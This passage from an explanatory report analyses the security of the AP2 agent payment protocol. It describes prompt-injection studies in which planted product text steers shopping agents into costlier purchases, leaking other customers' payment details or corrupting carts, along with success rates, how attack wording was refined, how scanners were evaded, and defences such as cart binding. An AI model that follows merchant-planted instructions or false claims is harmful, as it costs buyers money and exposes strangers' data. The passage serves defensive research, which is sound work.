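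*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2025) includes a hash of the agent's program in its identity. The agent then produces a zero-knowledge proof that this program ran correctly, without revealing its private data. On an Apple M1 chip, each step took 15 to 40 seconds to prove, but checking a proof took less than a tenth of a second. Proving a face check, a configuration check and three turns of conversation took about 163 seconds. At about 40 seconds per turn, the shoe buyer's agent could fit only about 90 turns into its hour.

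The proof also doesn't cover the language model, which is the part of the agent most likely to misbehave. The model runs on another company's server, and Lin and colleagues' system proves only which server sent its answers. If that company changed the model but kept the same address, the proof would still pass.

Another proposal covered by Otsuka and colleagues puts a hash of the model's parameters and the software version in the agent's DID document, so that changing the model invalidates the agent's identity. But the hash is only a claim until the merchant has evidence of which model is running, and a provider that rents its model from another company may not be able to supply that evidence. Even a correct hash can't show whether planted text has manipulated the agent, because such text changes the model's input without changing its parameters. Otsuka and colleagues note that an agent hijacked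 in this way still has a valid signature and a matching model hash.

If the sock mandate were bound to the whole agent, any software update would also invalidate it, and the buyer would have to approve it again. The provider could avoid this by having merchants accept any version it has signed, but the merchants would then be trusting the provider's judgement about each update.

It seems more useful to bind the agent key to the signer's code alone. The provider could then replace the model at any time, because the signer's checks would not depend on the model. The signer is small, its developers could publish it for review, and it would rarely need to change. Its task is also exact, because it has to compare each order with the buyer's limits and refuse a second purchase under a mandate meant for one. If the signer ran in an enclave, attestation could show a merchant that this code controlled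 the key, even on a machine with a dishonest administrator. The enclave would also have to prevent the administrator from restoring an old copy of the signer's purchase record, which would let the signer approve a second purchase under the same mandate. AP2 defines no constraint on how an agent protects its key, but developers could add one.

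## When a valid mandate authorises an unwanted action

A signer that checks every order against the buyer's limits will still sign for shoes she didn't want if they fall within those limits. Suppose her open Checkout Mandate lists two acceptable pairs from Example Shoes, a plain trail runner at $90 and a waterproof one at $145, both including tax and delivery, and the limit is still $150. She told the agent in the chat that she wanted the cheaper pair unless it had sold out. The shop falsely claims in a product description that it has discontinued the $90 pair. The agent reads this and orders the $145 pair.

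### An order that passes every check

The waterproof pair is on the buyer's list, the shop is the one she named, and the price of 14,500 cents is below her limit of 15,000. All the signatures and hashes are genuine, because nobody altered anything after she signed, but she still pays $55 more than she needed to.

Let *W* be the set of purchases she wants. A verifier tests only whether a purchase is in *A*(*M*), the set that her mandate permits, so the unwanted purchases that pass are those in

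*A*(*M*) \ *W*

meaning everything that is in *A*(*M*) but not in *W*. No verifier can test for *W*, because her preference exists only in the chat. She couldn't easily have put it in the mandate either. AP2's constraints either pass or fail, and none of them can express "the cheaper pair if it's in stock".

The gap widens as she leaves the agent more choice. The original shoe mandate named one product, so the item check would have rejected the waterproof pair. With no item constraint, the agent could buy anything the shop sells for up to $150. A buyer who wants help choosing has to accept some gap, since an agent with only one permitted purchase has nothing to choose. Even if the shop is honest, the agent could misread its stock list and place the same order.

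### A draft or a screen that misstates her wish

An error in drafting, displaying or approving a mandate can also leave the buyer with a valid mandate for something she never asked for.

Aviv and colleagues describe several such errors. The agent may fill in missing limits instead of asking, and draft too broad a mandate. The screen may show a summary that differs from the signed fields. An attacker who takes over the approval screen may show the buyer a harmless decoy while her approval signs a different mandate. A tool connected to the agent may display a prompt that looks like AP2's approval step but leaves no record of consent.

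In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The shopping agent uses several cooperating models, and one of them compares each draft mandate with the user's request and raises an alarm if the draft is looser. An update has reworded that model's instructions, so it now accepts a looser draft when the circumstances seem to justify one. The merchant claims in its terms that a $50 purchase may need a limit of up to $80, and its quoting tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The agent's software turns this into a draft mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who receives the money. The checking model raises no alarm, and the approval screen describes the looser terms as room for checkout costs. The user approves, and the merchant charges $80.

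The screen correctly shows both the $80 ceiling and that there is no payee limit. The constraint checks also work as designed, but the limit they enforce came from the merchant. Like the `risk_data` attack, this one ran on the researchers' own testbed and shows only that such a chain of errors is possible.

The camera attack is one of five demonstrations in the August 2026 analysis of AP2 version 0.2. The five demonstrations cover the eight threats that Aviv and colleagues rate as high, out of 48 in their catalogue. Ten of the 48 threats concern mandates whose effect differs from what the user intended. The threat of an attacker poisoning the agent's working context before the mandate exists scores 7.2 out of 10, just above the 7.0 threshold for a high rating.

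One person assigned the scores, but eight outside raters applied the same method to a sample of 25 threats and reached the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%). This suggests the ratings are reasonably reproducible, but they rank threats by severity and don't estimate how often attacks would succeed. To check the catalogue, the researchers also ran an automated threat-modelling tool based on a language model. It found 32 of the 48 threats, at least in part, and no threats missing from the catalogue. Two outside reviewers judged the other 16 to be valid and distinct. The tool and the catalogue both relied on the same description of AP2's lifecycle and security properties, which may explain some of the overlap between them.

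AP2's ban on language models in the trusted surface removes one cause of a misleading screen. Aviv and colleagues assume that developers obey the ban, but they treat faithful display as a separate requirement that a deployment can fail to meet. They recommend that the surface show the exact maximum, state plainly when the mandate doesn't restrict the payee, sign only what it displayed, and reject a maximum above the user's limit. That last check requires the user's limit, which in the shoe example she gave only to the agent. She could type "$150" into the trusted surface herself, which would take a few seconds and add no interruption because she is already at the screen.

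### Tests with planted product text

Two studies measured how easily text can steer a shopping agent that uses AP2. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) published a small test, *Whispers of Wealth*, in January, before version 0.2 existed. Their agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-range Google model, and followed AP2's procedure for a buyer who is present. In every trial, the user asked for outdoor basketball shoes.

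In ten trials without an attack, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. The researchers then hid instructions in one product's description, and the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six, the ranking clearly went against the user's preferences, such as her choice of brand. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so the effect of the hidden text is less certain.

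In another ten trials, a dishonest user tried to obtain someone else's account data. The agent exposed the data twice and made a partial attempt three more times. With so few trials, the true exposure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. Debi and colleagues wrote the attacks by hand, used one shopping task and tested no defence. They also measured product rankings, and a buyer who was present could still have rejected the top product.

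Louck and colleagues ran a much larger test in September 2026, on the unmodified sample software for AP2 version 0.2. Their benchmark has 1,544 scenarios, 1,050 of which are harmless. They assumed an honest user and a dishonest merchant who controls the text of product listings, and they tested three kinds of attack:

- Vault Whisper contains an instruction that makes the agent look up another customer's payment methods.
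- Branded Whisper contains an instruction that corrupts the cart, for example by raising a price, adding an item or redirecting the payment.
- Selection Whisper contains no instruction. It makes a false factual claim about stock or about which product replaces which, as in the shoe example, and the agent's own reasoning leads it to the dearer product.

AP2's sample agents use a line of small, cheap Google models called Flash-Lite by default, and the main results come from that line.

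| Attack | Model | Trials | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| Branded Whisper | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% | 42% to 69% |
| Selection Whisper | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% | 63% to 81% |

The third rate comes from the successor to the model used for the first two. On the older model, Selection Whisper succeeded in only 23.3% of trials.

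The first two rates also come from the last of three rounds in which the researchers improved the wording. Over those rounds, the Vault Whisper rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90%, and the Branded Whisper rate from 14% to 34% to 56%. A merchant could rewrite its listings in the same way, so the final rates are a fair guide to what persistence can achieve, but a weaker guide to a first attempt. No real shoppers took part, and the Selection Whisper rate counts recommendations, some of which an attentive buyer would have turned down.

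Selection Whisper succeeded against all 17 Google models in the study, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%, and the larger Pro models were no safer. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 61.9% when its replies were complete. It had first seemed to resist every attack because a limit on reply length cut off its answers before they named a product. The attack succeeded in 41.1% of trials against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (confidence interval 0.2% to 6.5%). Claude Opus 5 typically declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand, checked availability with the merchant or suggested a third product.

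So a model can learn to treat a merchant's claim as something to verify. Louck and colleagues argue that a buyer still can't get this resistance by choosing a certain vendor or paying more. One of their examples is weak, because it compares two models that cost the same and both leaked payment details often (95% and 85%). A comparison between two Google models is more convincing. The open model Gemma 4 leaked them in 5% of trials and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 95%, although each figure is based on only 20 trials. A merchant or payment company also can't require a resistant model, because the key in a mandate doesn't identify the agent's model.

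Other software had the same weakness. A shopping agent built on uAgents, a framework unrelated to AP2, chose the more expensive product in all 30 trials with one false claim and in none of 30 without it. Google's own consumer assistant ignored the claim in all eight trials when a user pasted it into the chat. When the assistant fetched a web page containing the most effective wording, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. Its filter evidently worked better on text the user entered than on pages the assistant fetched, and a shop's claims normally reach the assistant through fetched pages.

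### AP2's case for containment

The security notes in AP2's documentation assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, which may cause an agent to choose malicious products or make poor purchases. According to the notes, the merchant's signature fixes the offer, and the constraint checks limit how bad the outcome can be even if the model chooses badly.

This is a strong argument, because the limit works without anyone recognising the attack. It holds against wording that no filter has seen, in any language, and even when an attacker completely controls the agent. Training a model to resist attacks can't provide this assurance. The buyer can also work out the worst case before she signs. If the verifiers work correctly, she pays at most $150, once, to Example Shoes, for a pair on her list. In the shoe example, she loses $55 but receives usable shoes and may be able to return them.

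Louck and colleagues provide evidence for this argument. They applied two of AP2's constraints to the results of successful attacks on 27 models from several companies. The list of permitted payees rejected all 634 redirected payments. A price ceiling set at the requested price rejected all 534 inflated prices, and a tight ceiling also rejected all 567 orders for more expensive products.

The ceiling accepted all 597 orders with an unrequested extra item, because their totals still matched the displayed price. The test did not include AP2's item constraint, which should reject an extra item listed on its own line in the order, as it rejected the added socks.

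The cap applies to each buyer, though, not to the merchant. If one false claim steers 10,000 buyers to a pair that costs $55 more, the shop takes in an extra $550,000, and no verifier detects a violation.

### Empty constraints and early lookups

Containment also depends on someone filling in the constraints. Louck and colleagues found that one of AP2's two sample shopping agents, the one for buyers who are present, creates both mandates without constraints. In the tests supplied with AP2's software, an empty list of constraints produces no violations. A developer who copied this sample for purchases made while the buyer is absent would get valid signatures but no cap.

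The finding is a weaker criticism of AP2's design than it first appears. When the buyer is present, AP2 is meant to protect her by having her read the finished order, not by setting constraints. The other sample agent, which buys when she is absent, does set a list of payees and a price range.

However, reading the order doesn't help much against a false claim about stock. The approval screen would accurately show a waterproof pair for $145, but if the agent had just told her that the shop no longer sold the $90 pair, she would have no reason to object. Her approval would be genuine but based on false information.

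The evidence is also limited for purchases made in the buyer's absence, where AP2's argument about constraints matters most. Louck and colleagues ran their live attacks on the sample for buyers who are present and left a live test of Selection Whisper on the other sample to future work. For purchases in the buyer's absence, they checked AP2's constraints only against recorded attack results.

The lookup of payment methods is a clearer exception to containment. In AP2's example of a purchase with the buyer present, the agent asks the credential provider which cards are available before it drafts the mandates, so constraints in those mandates can't limit the request. In the sample software, the agent supplies the email address that identifies the customer, and the Vault Whisper attack gets it to supply someone else's.

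The agent then receives a label such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", and the merchant may be able to read it too. Nobody can charge the card with the label alone, so the harm is mainly a loss of privacy for a customer who may have had nothing to do with the purchase.

The credential provider could stop the leak with an ordinary access check that refuses to look up any account other than the one logged in. Louck and colleagues accept this, but they want the protocol to require the protection so that it doesn't depend on each provider's software. They reported the flaw to the protocol's vendor, which accepted it as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer. The flaw was still in the sample software when they wrote their paper.

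### Tighter constraints

The buyer can shrink the gap by permitting less. If she had set the limit at $95 instead of $150, the credential provider would have rejected the $145 pair. She could also have listed only the $90 pair. Both changes use constraints that AP2 already defines, so merchants and payment companies wouldn't need new software.

A narrow mandate can stop the agent from completing the purchase when circumstances change. If delivery costs $6 more than expected, the total is $96, which exceeds the $95 limit, and the purchase fails. If the only listed pair really has sold out, the agent has to call the buyer out of her meeting or give up. A limit of $95 also assumes that she knows the price beforehand. Someone who wants "decent trail runners for under $150" hasn't seen the products yet, and a limit of $150 accurately reflects what she is willing to pay.

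### Binding the cart to the listing

Louck and colleagues propose additional checks called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). The main ones compare structured data without assessing whether a product description is honest.

For the lookup, the agent in A-VIP no longer supplies an email address. It sends only its login session number, and the credential provider works out whose session it is. The provider returns a single-use token tied to that session, the cart's hash and the merchant that may redeem it. Planted text can no longer be used to direct the lookup to another customer, because the request has no field for naming one. The researchers confirmed the design with a program that explores every state of a small model with three users and two sessions, assuming that the cryptography works.

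For the cart, software records the identifier, price and currency of each product when the merchant displays it. It later accepts the cart only if:

- every line matches a recorded product and price;
- no quantity is higher than the user requested;
- the currency is one that the merchant displayed;
- the total equals the sum of the lines.

A-VIP also requires the payee to be the merchant that displayed the product. These rules rejected all seven kinds of corrupted cart in the study, and checking a cart took about 0.04 milliseconds. A legitimate order that matches its listing needs no extra approval. However, tax, delivery and discounts must appear as separate lines that the merchant displayed or the user authorised, so a shop that combined them into one unexplained total would have its legitimate orders rejected.

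The recorded listing has to be trustworthy too. Louck and colleagues have an "honest shopping agent" record it, but AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code that the model can't influence would have to record the listing, because a manipulated agent could falsify it along with the cart.

None of these checks catches the $145 pair, because the shop displayed it at that price. In the study, the checks accepted all 68 carts that resulted from successful Selection Whisper attacks.

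A-VIP also includes a scanner for suspicious wording in product descriptions, which its developers rightly treat as a secondary measure. The scanner wrongly flagged 12% of harmless texts in a deliberately difficult set of 50. When language models rewrote the attacks to get past it, 79% of the Branded Whisper instructions and 17% of the Vault Whisper ones succeeded.

### Asking the buyer again

For choices that match the listing, A-VIP uses price as a fallback check. It finds the cheapest product that meets the user's stated requirements and asks for confirmation if the agent has chosen a more expensive one. It doesn't ask about choices within a budget the user has set.

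When no budget was stated, the rule flagged all 68 steered carts. This was almost guaranteed, since each attack promoted a more expensive product. In a further test of 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice, the rule interrupted all 16 users who hadn't stated a budget and none of the 8 who had.

Louck and colleagues conclude that a budget removes the unnecessary questions without reducing coverage. That is true only if everything within the budget counts as authorised. The shoe buyer set a $150 budget, so the rule would allow the agent to buy the $145 pair without asking her.

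A stricter version could ask the buyer whenever the agent picks a more expensive match, even within the budget. It would catch the waterproof pair, but it would have interrupted all 24 of those honest users. They all wanted the more expensive product, so ordinary shoppers would see the question less often. As a compromise, the buyer could set a margin on the trusted surface, such as "ask me if it costs over $30 more than the cheapest match". Nobody has tested such a rule with AP2, but it would catch a $55 difference and ignore small ones.

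| Remedy | The $145 pair | What else it catches | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price limit close to $90 | Rejected | Inflated prices | When the total rises above the limit |
| Only the $90 pair listed | Rejected | Substitutes and separately listed extras | When that pair has sold out |
| Cart bound to the listing | Accepted | Changed prices, undisplayed items and redirected payments | None if the order matches the listing |
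| Approval for a dearer match, except within a budget | Accepted | Dearer choices when the buyer set no budget | 16 of 16 honest requests without a budget, 0 of 8 with one |
| Approval for any dearer match | Sent to the buyer | Dearer choices within a budget | All 24 of the same requests |

A merchant or credential provider could call the buyer back with AP2's `unresolved_constraint` error, but the merchant may be the one making the false claim, and the credential provider doesn't see the basket. The comparison would therefore have to run in ordinary code on the agent's side, ideally with catalogue data from more than one shop, because a dishonest merchant could also mark the $90 pair as out of stock in its own data.

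The question only helps if the buyer reads it and learns something from it. A screen that repeated the agent's explanation would repeat the shop's false claim, and she would probably approve the purchase. A more useful screen would show both pairs with their prices and mark the cheaper pair's availability as unconfirmed. Even then, no price rule can catch a shop that steers the agent between two pairs at the same price or bundles an unwanted accessory into a single product. Louck and colleagues leave those cases to marketplaces' rules for sellers.
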